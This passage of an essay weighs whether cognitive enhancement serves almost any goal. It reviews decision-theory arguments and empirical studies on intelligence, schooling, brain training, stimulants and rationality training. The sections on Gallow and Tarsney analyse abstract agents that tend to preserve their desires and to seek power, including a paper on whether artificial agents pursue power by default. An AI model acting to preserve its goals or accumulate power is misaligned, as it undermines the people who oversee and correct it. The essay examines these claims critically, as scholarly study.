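The holidaymaker, the investor and Sia would each do at least as well with the information as without it if they could decide in advance how to use it and then stick to the decision. Sia, for instance, would refuse to pay the 90, hand back one paperclip anyway and end up with 99. All three would therefore benefit from an enhancement that made them better at keeping resolutions.

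### When a false belief turns out better

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich questions whether true beliefs are always the most useful ones. He describes a man who has a true belief about when his flight leaves, catches the plane and dies when it crashes. If the man had believed that it left later, he would have missed it and survived, so a false belief would have served his goals better.

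The natural reply is to judge a way of forming beliefs by the results one could expect beforehand. Suppose the man takes 200 flights in his life and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal crash. If he always believed the wrong departure time, he would miss all 200 flights to avoid a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying in one. Stich's case shows that a true belief can have terrible consequences, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be less accurate about departure times.

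This reply doesn't cover false beliefs whose benefits are predictable. A doctor might know in advance that a patient with exaggerated hopes is more likely to complete a difficult course of treatment. Accurate information would then change the patient's chances as well as their beliefs, a possibility that Good's theorem also excludes by assumption.

### An agent with randomly chosen desires

These exceptions concern particular agents. Gallow also asks what to expect of an agent when we know nothing about what it wants. He supposes that Sia's desires are random. Her desires give every possible world, meaning every way that things could turn out, a score for how much she wants it. The scores meet three conditions:

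- Every world has the same expected score.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that figure as the same amount below it.
- Learning the score of one world reveals nothing about the score of another.

Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow proves that for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When she has three or more options, however, she can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

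1. **Leaving less to chance.** If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is that world's score, which could be very high or very low. If an act could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of their scores, so it tends to be middling and is less likely to be the best available. Gallow's proof adds the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution.
2. **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing her desires would make her choose the first. If she keeps them, she will get whichever she now prefers. She is therefore comparing one world with the better of two others. If the three scores are independent draws from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times out of three.
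3. **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia can take a prize now or wait and choose from nine others. If the scores are again independent draws from one distribution, the first prize is her favourite of the ten only one time in ten, so she will wait nine times out of ten.

These biases don't include one toward cognitive enhancement. Gallow thinks that, if anything, enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia won't know which choices she will make once she is smarter. The first bias would then count slightly against enhancement.

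Gallow also gives an example in which enhancement would be irrational. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, becoming smarter first would only delay the delivery. He doesn't treat this example as a refutation of Bostrom.

The main objection to Gallow's conclusion is that none of his models contains an act that, like enhancement, makes the agent better at getting what it wants later. Such an act is easy to add. Suppose Sia faces ten buttons that each produce a different outcome, and she doesn't know which does what. She can press one immediately and get a random outcome, or she can first work out the wiring, without giving anything up, and get her favourite. As long as she cares only about the outcome and isn't indifferent between all ten, she will work out the wiring first, whatever her desires are.

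This is consistent with Gallow's proof, which compares complete plans, such as pressing the seventh button immediately and working out the wiring before pressing the button for the fourth outcome. Sia prefers the second plan only if she likes the fourth outcome more than the average one, and the probability that she does is one half. But her best plan still begins with working out the wiring, and the question of whether agents will seek enhancement is about that first step.

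The example also makes it doubtful that enhancement generally leaves more to chance. Sia knows which outcome she will get after working out the wiring, even though she doesn't know which button she will press.

Gallow could answer that a real agent may care about things besides the outcome, such as how long it spends on the wiring. Some agents with random desires would then prefer to press a button immediately. How often this happens depends on how strongly the agent cares about such details. Gallow's model gives nearly identical worlds unrelated scores, but people usually want similar things about equally, so the model probably exaggerates how often small details would outweigh the outcome.

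### Enhancement as a gain in power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general argument that enhancement is useful. He calls a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes a lottery, and says an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Cognitive improvement can increase power by helping an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. If the agent gives up nothing to get information, having it never narrows the range of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore it.

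Tarsney also gives his agents random desires, but he makes weaker assumptions than Gallow. No outcome gets special treatment, any pattern of desires is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He then proves two results:

- If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it widens the range in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some cost or risk to get it.

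The second result applies to the ten buttons. If Sia doesn't know the wiring, the only lottery she can get gives each outcome a 10 percent chance. Once she knows the wiring, she can give the outcomes any probabilities she likes.

Gallow thinks claims of this kind can be too easy to establish. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, of course it is useful, but so is being able to dance the Macarena without sacrificing anything. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may be willing to give something up for power. Few agents would give up much to be able to dance the Macarena, but an agent with any goals would give up something for an ability that widened its range of options in every direction.

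A more serious limitation is that real enhancements usually close off some options while opening others. A student who spends three years on a degree can't spend them travelling. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face choices that his two results cover exactly. He also proves that unless we know more about the agents' goals, no way of ranking situations by power can correctly predict the more likely choice in every case.

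Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent and leaves the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should choose the first ability, which guarantees success, over the second, which gives a 92 percent chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. Likewise, courses on spotting dangers and on inventing new methods could both improve someone's thinking, but which would help more depends on what that person wants.

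### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin argues that claims about what is useful for almost any goal are incomplete until we say what we are comparing an act with. Doing nothing doesn't work as a fixed standard for judging whether an act promotes a goal, because it is sometimes the best way to succeed, as when a job applicant is certain to get the post unless they pester the employer. Sharadin shows that other fixed standards have similar problems, and concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act.

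This is why some claims that sound alarming are no cause for concern. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he is almost always more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But we have no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to have to choose between the two.

Sharadin applies this to the pursuit of resources, and the same analysis extends to enhancement. For buying a stick of gum, a million dollars is no better than one dollar, and a doctorate is no better than being able to count change. For harder goals, whether enhancement helps depends on what the agent would do instead. Taking a memory course may improve a student's chance of passing an exam if the student would otherwise watch television, but may reduce it if the student would otherwise study the syllabus. The best alternative to enhancement is often to work on the goal directly.

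Sharadin argues that even if having more intelligence or resources is better, seeking an extreme amount is typically harder than seeking a moderate amount and can fail in worse ways. He applies this to goals with no natural end point, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, which may seem to be an exception because more intelligence or resources could always help.

Sharadin also considers another account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. Someone who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal with each grain they count. Becoming smarter doesn't get any grains counted, so on this account it wouldn't promote the goal. But learning to count wouldn't promote it either, which suggests the account leaves out ordinary preparation. He notes that its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability.

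### How much of Bostrom's claim survives

Suppose an agent still has important decisions to make, is unsure about some of them and can keep its resolutions. Such an agent would almost certainly benefit from an enhancement that required no sacrifice, left its goals unchanged and went unnoticed by others. Gallow and Sharadin don't refute this, but they do show that we can infer little from it about whether the agent should make sacrifices for enhancement.

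Most of the exceptions concern a single fact, fault or decision, while enhancement can improve many decisions. Someone selling a used car may be better off not knowing its condition, but still benefit from better judgement about jobs and mortgages. Greater intelligence would be almost useless only to an agent whose life was like Sia's errand, with one easy goal and little time to pursue it, and few adults live like that.

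The exceptions can still make the benefit much smaller. Training that raised the mechanic's accuracy from 60 to 70 percent was worth 15,600 over 30 years without discounting, which justified a course that cost 5,000 and had an even chance of working. But if the mechanic could phone the reliable engineer about nine repairs out of ten, the training would be worth only 1,560. The mechanic would still benefit from being more skilled, but the course would no longer be worth taking, because its expected gain of 780 would be less than its cost.

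## What intelligence and decision skill do for people's lives

The mechanic's gains from better diagnosis were easy to add up because the case was imaginary, but nobody can work out how much better each decision in a real person's life would have gone with more intelligence. Researchers can instead test people when they are young and see how they are doing decades later. The results give a rough idea of how large *B*, the benefit of being enhanced, might be for an ordinary adult.

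### How closely success follows intelligence

The sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies of this kind in a 2007 meta-analysis, which forms part of Strenze (2015), *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*. In the most suitable studies, people took an intelligence test before about age 19 and reported their education, occupation or income after about 29. The table shows the correlations Strenze found, and what each would imply for individuals if test scores and outcomes both followed a bell curve.

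| | Correlation with intelligence | Share of the differences between people it accounts for | Chance that the more intelligent of two random people is ahead | Chance that someone with an IQ of 115 is above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | .56 | 31% | 69% | 75% |
| Occupation | .45 | 20% | 65% | 69% |
| Income | .23 | 5% | 57% | 59% |

An IQ of 115, higher than that of about 84 percent of people, raises the chance of an above-average income only from 50 to 59 percent. Many clever people earn little. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared the military test scores of Finnish men with their later earnings. About a quarter of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings had scored higher than the typical man at the 80th percentile of earnings.

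A correlation of .23 between intelligence and income can still mean a large difference in pay. Suppose that being one standard deviation higher on the income scale means earning twice as much. People with an IQ of 115 would then typically earn about 17 percent more than people with an IQ of 100. On a salary of £30,000, that is about £5,000 a year, or £200,000 over a 40-year career. Five extra IQ points would be worth about £1,600 a year, if intelligence causes the difference in pay.

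Intelligence might not cause the success it correlates with. Strenze describes three explanations for the correlations. The first is that intelligent people succeed because they are better at solving everyday problems. The second is that well-off parents give their children both high test scores and good careers. If this were the only explanation, becoming smarter would not help anyone's career. The third is that schools and employers select people by their test scores, in which case becoming smarter would mainly help those who had yet to take the tests.

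Family background can't fully explain the link between intelligence and success, because it would then predict success better than intelligence does. Strenze found that parents' income had a correlation of .20 with their children's income, slightly lower than the correlation between intelligence and income. Intelligence also still predicted success in most studies that adjusted for parents' education, occupation and income. Family background still predicted success after researchers adjusted for intelligence, which suggests that both matter.

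### What happens when intelligence changes

Comparing siblings accounts more strictly for family background, because siblings usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. *More than general intelligence* cites several such comparisons as evidence that intelligence itself affects people's social and economic position. In one of them, *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve* (1995), Korenman and Winship found that the estimated effects of IQ on adult success were about as large when they compared siblings as when they compared unrelated people. They also concluded that family background mattered at least as much as IQ. However, siblings can still differ in health or personality, so the more intelligent one may earn more for some other reason.

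Better evidence comes from events that changed children's intelligence for reasons unrelated to their families. A fetus needs iodine for its brain to develop normally, and the soil and water in parts of the United States contained little of it. In 1924 the Morton Salt Company began selling iodised salt nationwide, and within about five years it was available almost everywhere. Babies in iodine-poor areas stood to gain the most.

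Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military records from the Second World War to study the effect of iodised salt on IQ. Recruits who scored well on the Army's general test were more likely to go to the Air Force, and the introduction of iodised salt made men from iodine-poor areas more likely to go there. They estimated from this that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points among those who had been most deficient.

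Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues (2018), in *When It Rains It Pours*, used a similar comparison to study what happened to people's working lives. Their measure of iodine deficiency in each state was how many First World War recruits had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland that lack of iodine can cause. They compared people born just before iodised salt arrived, in 1920–23, with people born in 1928–31, and checked whether the later group had gained more in states with more goitre. Between a state a quarter of the way up the goitre ranking and one three quarters of the way up, they found these differences in the gains:

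- Total income rose by 11 percent more.
- The share of people in work rose by 0.7 percentage points more.
- Women's income rose by 15 percent more, but the income of men in work by only about 1 percent more.
- Time spent in education rose by about two weeks more.

The economists measured the 11 percent gain on an income scale that could include people with no income. On that scale, one person going from nothing to $10,000 a year counts for about as much as 100 people each getting a 10 percent raise, so the extra people in work could account for about two thirds of the gain. Most of the gain came from young women, many of whom would otherwise have had no paid job, while men who already worked gained little. To convert these figures into a return per IQ point, we would need to know how much the average IQ rose in each state, because the estimate of 15 points applies only to the most deficient.

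Lead damages the developing brain, so studies of childhood exposure show what happens when intelligence falls. Reuben, Caspi and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status at Age 38 Years*, followed 565 New Zealanders whose blood had been tested at age 11. Each additional 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with an adult IQ about 1.6 points lower and a lower-status occupation, after the researchers adjusted for childhood IQ and family background. Most of the lead came from petrol fumes, which reached rich and poor children alike, so poverty is unlikely to explain these differences.

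But the lower IQs accounted for only part of the difference in occupation. Lead also affects self-control and behaviour. In *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories*, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2020) followed 800,000 Swedish children while the country phased out leaded petrol, and found that changes in skills other than intelligence explained a sizeable share of the effects on crime and education. Attributing all the harm from lead to lost IQ points would therefore overstate the value of intelligence.

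Both kinds of study concern changes early in life, which can affect a person's schooling, choice of career and choice of partner. Someone who had the same gain in intelligence at 40 would already have made most of those decisions, so *B* would probably be smaller for them than for a baby.

### Whether the returns run out

A successful professional might suspect that they are already clever enough, and *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) seems to support this. The study compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

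This result concerns how able high earners are, whereas someone considering enhancement wants to know how much more they would earn if they were more able. The two can come apart when luck matters. Suppose that 1,000 men have the following jobs:

| | Ordinary pay | Good pay | Top pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 men of average ability | 720 | 135 | 45 |
| 100 men of high ability | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Share of earners who have high ability | 5% | 27% | 18% |

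As in Sweden, men of high ability make up a smaller share of top earners than of good earners. Yet a man of high ability has a 10 percent chance of top pay, compared with 5 percent for a man of average ability, and a 60 percent chance of at least good pay, compared with 20 percent. Most top earners are men of average ability because there are so many more men of average ability who could get lucky. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes models by Denrell and Liu that produce the same pattern when early successes make later ones more likely.

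The plateau also doesn't appear in neighbouring countries. Terviö found that average ability in Finland rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. He also found that average earnings increased with ability at every level, most steeply at the very top and bottom. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Cowen (2024), in *IQ matters more at the very top*, quotes their result that the top 1 percent of earners score about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who score only about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 percent.

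Nobody has fully explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the two countries may draw the line between earnings and investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Another possibility is that some future top earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test, which men took before military service.

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested whether there is a point beyond which more ability stops helping or starts to hurt. They found no such point in four long-running studies of more than 48,000 people in the United States and Britain, which covered health and social life as well as education and work. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or were almost unrelated to it. The few departures from a straight line were tiny or did not appear in the other studies.

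I think this is better evidence than the Swedish plateau, because it starts from people's ability and measures the outcomes that follow. It suggests that someone with an IQ of 120 would gain about as much from a few more points as someone with an IQ of 100. Ordinary tests don't distinguish well between extremely intelligent people, though, so the returns could change at the top.

### Decision skill apart from intelligence

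Most of this research used intelligence tests, which don't directly measure how well people choose means to their goals. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) tried to measure that skill in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*. They gave 360 adults seven kinds of task. Some tested whether people changed their answer when the same problem was worded differently, and others tested whether they stuck with a failing plan because they had already spent money on it.

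The participants also reported which of a long list of bad outcomes they had experienced, from letting food go off to spending a night in a jail cell. The researchers scored people only on outcomes they could have experienced, so only those who had married were scored on divorce. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence and social background. *Real-World Correlates of Performance on Heuristics and Biases Tasks in a Community Sample* (Toplak, West and Stanovich, 2017) found a similar link between reasoning errors and everyday problems.

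These findings suggest that better decision skill would help people even if their intelligence stayed the same. But it is hard to control for intelligence completely, because no test measures it perfectly. Suppose decision tasks and IQ tests both measured only intelligence, each correlating .8 with it, and intelligence correlated −.4 with bad outcomes. The decision tasks would then correlate −.32 with bad outcomes. After controlling for IQ scores, a correlation of about −.16 would remain, even though decision skill played no separate role. Part of the link between decision skill and outcomes in the real studies could have arisen this way.

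People's own reports can cover events that few official records would show, such as missing a flight or quarrelling with a friend over money, and people usually know whether these things have happened to them. But they may forget or conceal some events, and careful people may remember more. The reports also don't show what caused what. Serious debts, for example, may make someone worried and tired, and so worse at decision tasks.

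A list of bad outcomes also misses some bad decisions and includes some good ones. A person who never applies for a better job or starts a business will have few failures to report, even if taking more risks would have served their goals. A divorce may be a good decision. So these studies give some reason to think that decision skill is valuable in its own right, but we can't tell from them how valuable an increase in it would be.

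### Gains at other people's expense, and goals other than income

Some of the benefits of intelligence come from getting ahead of other people. If ten people apply for one job and one of them becomes smarter, that person's chances improve and the others' fall. If all ten become equally smarter, their chances stay the same, although the employer may get a better worker. Adhvaryu and colleagues found that the women who benefited from iodine married richer and better-educated men, which helped those women but may have left fewer such men for others.

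An individual deciding whether to seek enhancement can count a higher rank as a real gain, provided that rivals don't enhance themselves too. A government deciding whether to enhance everyone can't multiply that gain by the population, and would have to look for benefits that don't depend on being ahead of others, such as doctors making fewer mistakes.

Income is also only one measure of whether people reach their goals. Happiness is another, and its correlation with intelligence is just .05 among the meta-analyses Strenze lists. With a correlation that small, the more intelligent of two people would be the happier one only about 52 percent of the time. Someone who mainly wants to be happy would therefore have much less reason to seek a higher IQ than one might infer from the figures for education.

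Happiness isn't everyone's goal either, and researchers rarely ask people what they want before measuring what they got. Strenze also lists a correlation of −.11 between intelligence and number of children. People want families of different sizes, so this correlation doesn't show whether intelligent people are more likely to have the number of children they want.

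## How hard it is to raise intelligence and rationality

Even when *B* is large, enhancement isn't worth pursuing if *p*, the chance of success, is too low or *C*, the cost, is too high. Researchers have tried enough methods on people to give a rough idea of both. They have also checked whether the gains last and whether they carry over to tasks people haven't practised, which is necessary for improving many different decisions.

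Many of these studies report gains in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale, so a gain of 0.2 is 3 points, which would lift an average person above 58 percent of the population.

### Schooling

Longer schooling raises intelligence test scores more reliably than anything else researchers have tried. The effect is hard to measure, because intelligent children tend to stay at school longer anyway. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways:

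- Some tested people before and after their schooling diverged, and adjusted for the first score. They found a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year.
- Some used reforms that made pupils stay at school longer. They found 2.1 points per year.
- Some compared children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, who are almost the same age but a year apart in schooling. They found 5.2 points per year.

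The last figure is probably higher than the lasting gain. The children were about ten when they took the tests, and none of the studies followed them into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly. Gains on those tests were 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others.

The reform studies are better evidence of a lasting effect, because their estimates did not shrink with age. An extra year of schooling still raised scores by about 2.4 points among people tested at 71. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences linked to longer schooling and also estimated a gain of about 2.4 points per year. But reforms mainly affect pupils who would otherwise have left school as soon as the law allowed, so the reform estimates don't show how much a 30-year-old would gain from a master's degree.

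The only studies of higher education are of the first kind, and Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* that these exaggerate the benefit. A childhood test measures intelligence with some error. If two children have the same score and only one later goes to university, that child was probably a little brighter than the score suggested, so the studies wrongly count some existing difference as an effect of university. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in British data, the estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year. They measured adult intelligence with a short numeracy test, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

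By the previous section's rough estimate, five IQ points are worth £1,600 a year to someone earning £30,000. A gain of 0.4 points would be worth about £130 a year, or £5,000 over a 40-year career. A year out of work costs this person £30,000 before any fees. Even the 2.1 points from the reform studies would bring in only about £27,000. People can have good reasons to go to university, such as the knowledge and the qualification, but a higher IQ is not enough by itself. A ten-year-old has no salary to give up, so the same gain costs much less in childhood.

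It is less clear how general the gains are. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots who took ten varied tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. The model that best fitted the results linked schooling directly to seven of the ten tests, and not to the general ability common to all ten. The other three tests all required people to hold items in mind, for example by repeating a list of digits backwards.

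Studies of children find broader effects. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found that schooling raised working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. *School changes minds* (2026) pooled 12 studies of younger children and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations in executive functions (mental control skills such as resisting distraction). The broad gains may fade over the decades while the specific skills survive, which would reconcile these results with the Scottish ones, but nobody has followed the same people for long enough to check.

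Gains from other interventions often fade. The psychologist John Protzko found in a meta-analysis, described in UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect*, that programmes designed to make young children more intelligent lose their effect after they end. Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* that such fading is typical of preschool and school interventions. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that the gains from extra years of schooling may last because they lead to more demanding jobs, which keep people in practice.

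### Brain training

Brain-training programs would be far cheaper than school if they worked. In *Putting brain training to the test* (2010), Owen and colleagues recruited 11,430 people through a BBC television programme and had them practise mental exercises online for six weeks. The participants got better at every exercise they practised but not at other tests, even ones that drew on similar abilities.

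Six weeks of short sessions may be too little training, but Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016) reached much the same conclusion in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, a review of the published studies that leading companies cited in their own support. They found extensive evidence that people improve at the trained tasks, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence of any benefit for distantly related tasks or everyday life. None of the studies met all the standards they considered essential. In the same year, the company behind Lumosity, a popular set of brain games, paid $2 million to settle a US government complaint about deceptive advertising.

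Newer trials haven't changed this conclusion much. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, a 2025 trial, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on either a commercial brain-training app or another activity. Those who used the app improved only on the app's own tasks.

*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pooled 55 studies of working memory training, most of which involved roughly 5 to 10 hours of practice. Some people trained on span tasks, which involve remembering a list. Others trained on updating tasks, such as saying whether each letter in a stream matches the one shown two places earlier. On tests of things other than working memory, span training had almost no effect (0.008 standard deviations), and updating training had a small one (0.12).

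A gain of 0.12 standard deviations is about 1.8 IQ points, which is close to what the reform studies found for a whole year of school. I doubt that ten hours of practice can produce that much, though if it can, everybody should do it. The studies had to have a comparison group, but that group didn't have to do anything as engaging as the training, so some of the gain could come from trained participants trying harder on the second test. The estimate also compares scores before and after training, which doesn't show that the gain lasts.

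The best case for brain training comes from a large American trial called ACTIVE. According to *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, the training consisted of ten 60- to 75-minute sessions in memory, reasoning or speed, with booster sessions for some participants one and three years later. The speed exercise trained people to take in complex scenes at a glance. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* reports that this exercise lowered the incidence of dementia over ten years by 29 to 48 percent, depending on how long people trained, and cites other studies in which people who did speed training had fewer falls and car crashes.

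That would be a remarkable benefit from about 12 hours of training. But the comparison group in ACTIVE had no contact with the trainers, so some of the benefit may come from the attention and company. The benefit is also slower decline in old age, which doesn't imply that the same training would help a healthy 30-year-old think better.

### Stimulants and modafinil

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate, often sold as Ritalin, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil for narcolepsy. Healthy people also take these drugs to study or work. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an early meta-analysis of methylphenidate in healthy people that found a very large effect of 1.4 standard deviations. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, the improvement was in memory, but attention and executive function did not improve significantly.

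Later estimates are much smaller. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reports that a dose of methylphenidate had an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations, with about 0.4 each for recall and sustained attention. Modafinil averaged 0.12, and the paper found no effect of dexamphetamine. *Enhancement stimulants* describes a placebo-controlled study that found no effect of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, on any of its many measures of memory, creativity and mental control. *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that drugs are no more effective than sleep, exercise or computer training.

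Laboratory tests of memory and attention are simple, and a drug might have a different effect on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults puzzles in which they had to pack a knapsack with the most valuable set of items it could carry. The obvious method, starting with the items that have the most value for their weight, often misses the best answer. At each of four sessions, held at least a week apart, participants took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

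People put in more effort on the drugs but did not perform better. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved items in or out of the knapsack six more times. They still found the best answer only about half the time, no more often than on the placebo, and their final knapsacks were worth slightly less. On all three drugs, each move also added less value. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to a less systematic approach, because even the first full knapsack people tried was more random than on the placebo.

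The drugs made people put more time and effort into thinking without improving their decisions, so the net value of the thinking fell. Someone who feels focused and works for longer may not notice this.

The effect also varied with how well people did on the placebo. Those who made above-average use of their moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the weakest performers improved. Luck on the placebo day can't easily explain this reversal, because luck alone would make the best performers about average on another day, not below average. With only 40 people, the size of the reversal is uncertain, but if it is real, these drugs are least useful to people who already think well.

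A dose of a stimulant wears off within hours, so any benefit lasts only as long as someone keeps taking the drug. Stimulants can also disturb sleep, raise the heart rate and cause dependence. *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”* notes that websites sell methylphenidate to British customers without a prescription.

### Training in rationality

Rationality might be easier to raise than intelligence, because many errors come from missing knowledge or from not stopping to think. The difficulty is again that improvements in one area may not carry over to others. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very well but are overconfident about general knowledge (Morewedge, Yoon et al., 2015, *Debiasing Decisions*). Extensive teaching can partly overcome this. Graduate training in psychology or medicine, for instance, makes people more likely to use statistics when reasoning about everyday problems.

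Morewedge and colleagues tested whether much shorter training would work. Volunteers either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a 60-minute detective game that elicited the same biases, showed players how biased their choices had been and gave them practice. One of the biases was confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Across two experiments, the games cut bias scores by 46 and 32 percent immediately, and by at least 24 percent two or three months later. The videos cut them by at least 19 percent both immediately and at the later test.

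The experiments also tested whether the training carried over to forms of bias it hadn't covered. The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the researchers tested people on three others as well. Two months later, players still did better on the untaught forms than they had before the game.

Neither experiment had an untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test before. People may also have behaved differently because they knew what the researchers were looking for. Sellier and colleagues (2019) dealt with both problems by giving one of the games to business students either before or after they worked on a case in one of their courses. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students it was related to the training. Those who had already played the game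 were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. The case was still a classroom exercise, but it is much closer to ordinary decisions than a questionnaire about biases.

Forecasting courses have been tested more rigorously, because forecasts can be checked against real events. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course of less than an hour on topics such as base rates and averaging several estimates. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues report that the course improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years.

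The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. An improvement of 10 percent might take a forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.18. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that is roughly the difference between being right 72 percent and 76 percent of the time. With such a gain, a mechanic would need to do very few repairs to make up for an hour's study. However, the volunteers had chosen to forecast in their free time, and less interested people might learn less.

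The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit in California, runs more ambitious training. Its workshops last several days, cost several thousand dollars and teach habits for planning, noticing one's own mistakes and following through on decisions. Its *2015 Longitudinal Study* surveyed participants before they attended and again about a year later, and they reported improvements in areas such as well-being and emotional stability. But the study had no comparison group, and people often sign up for a workshop when their lives are going badly and would have improved anyway. Participants may also have wanted to feel that their money was well spent. The survey is therefore much weaker evidence than the forecasting trials, although it measured something closer to what most people want.

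### Why we should expect it to be hard

Methods for making a healthy brain work better have produced small gains. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg gave a general reason to expect this in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). Natural selection has shaped the human brain for a very long time, so if a simple change would make us better off, such as a little more of a chemical the brain already produces, we might expect to have it already. They propose asking of every enhancement why we don't. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

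In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), Hills and Hertwig describe how improving an ability might do harm. Someone who concentrates harder on one thing is slower to notice anything else, so performance can rise with concentration up to a point and then fall. A stimulant could then help people who are below that point and harm people who have reached it, which fits the reversal that Bowman and colleagues later found in the knapsack puzzles. Improving one ability can also make something else worse. For example, a larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous.

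Bostrom and Sandberg give three kinds of answer that would let an enhancement pass their test.

1. **Conditions have changed.** The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. This was a serious cost when food was scarce, but it matters little to someone with a full fridge.
2. **We want something different.** Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, whatever else they do to us. An enhancement that led people to have fewer children could still serve their goals very well.
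3. **Natural selection couldn't produce it.** Evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be at least tolerable, and it takes many generations. Some good designs are out of its reach, and others would need more time.

It is easy to explain why evolution hasn't already provided the benefits of iodised salt, because people moved to places where the soil didn't provide enough iodine. The same is true of schooling and statistics courses, because no set of genes could have contained algebra or the false alarm rate of a medical test. Stimulants are harder to explain, because the body makes its own dopamine and fairly small genetic changes could have raised the level. The best defence of stimulants is that conditions have changed, since our ancestors didn't spend eight hours a day on paperwork. This would justify taking them for dull work, but not for hard problems.

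Differences between people weaken the argument. Some people are far more intelligent than others, and Brown, Wai and Chabris found no level at which more ability starts to do harm. If intelligence had large hidden drawbacks, we would expect to see them in the most intelligent people. One possible explanation is that many of the differences come from slightly harmful mutations that natural selection hasn't yet removed. Correcting them would be an improvement without a trade-off, but it might require changes to thousands of genes. So the argument, which applies only to minds that evolved, gives us good reason to distrust a simple pill but little reason to think that large gains are impossible.

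### Borrowing ability from tools

A person with a calculator can multiply large numbers without being any better at arithmetic. The evolutionary argument doesn't apply to tools like this, because they leave the brain as it is. They count as enhancement on the broad definition, but we have to distinguish how well someone does with the tool from how well they do without it. Trials of artificial intelligence (AI) show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

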